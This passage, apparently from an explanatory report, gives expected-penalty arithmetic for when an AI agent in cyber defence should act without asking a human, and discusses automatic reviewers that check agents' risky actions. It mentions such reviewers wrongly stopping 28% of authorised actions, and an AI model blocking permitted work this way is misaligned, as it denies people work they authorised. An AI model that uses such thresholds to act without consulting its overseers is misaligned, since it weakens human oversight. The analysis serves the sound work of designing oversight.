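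None of the tasks involved cyber defence, where asking can also do harm because an attacker may move to the next machine while the agent waits for an answer. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a wrongful disconnection, 1 for asking, and a further 2 for waiting if the attack is real. Asking then has an expected penalty of $1 + 2p$, where $p$ is the chance that the attack is real, and the agent should act when $4(1-p) < 1 + 2p$. The penalty for waiting lowers the threshold for acting from 75% to 50%. If the agent can quickly reverse a block, a mistake does less harm and the threshold is lower still. Wiping a server that has no backup would need a much higher threshold, so a defender shouldn't use the same one for every action.

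OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. Such a reviewer answers faster than a person, which justifies consulting it more often. But it can stop legitimate work. If it wrongly stops 28% of authorised actions, like the reviewers in SteerBench-Work, and each wrongful stop carries a penalty of 2, then consulting it about an authorised action carries an average penalty of about 0.56, more than half the penalty for asking a person in the earlier example.
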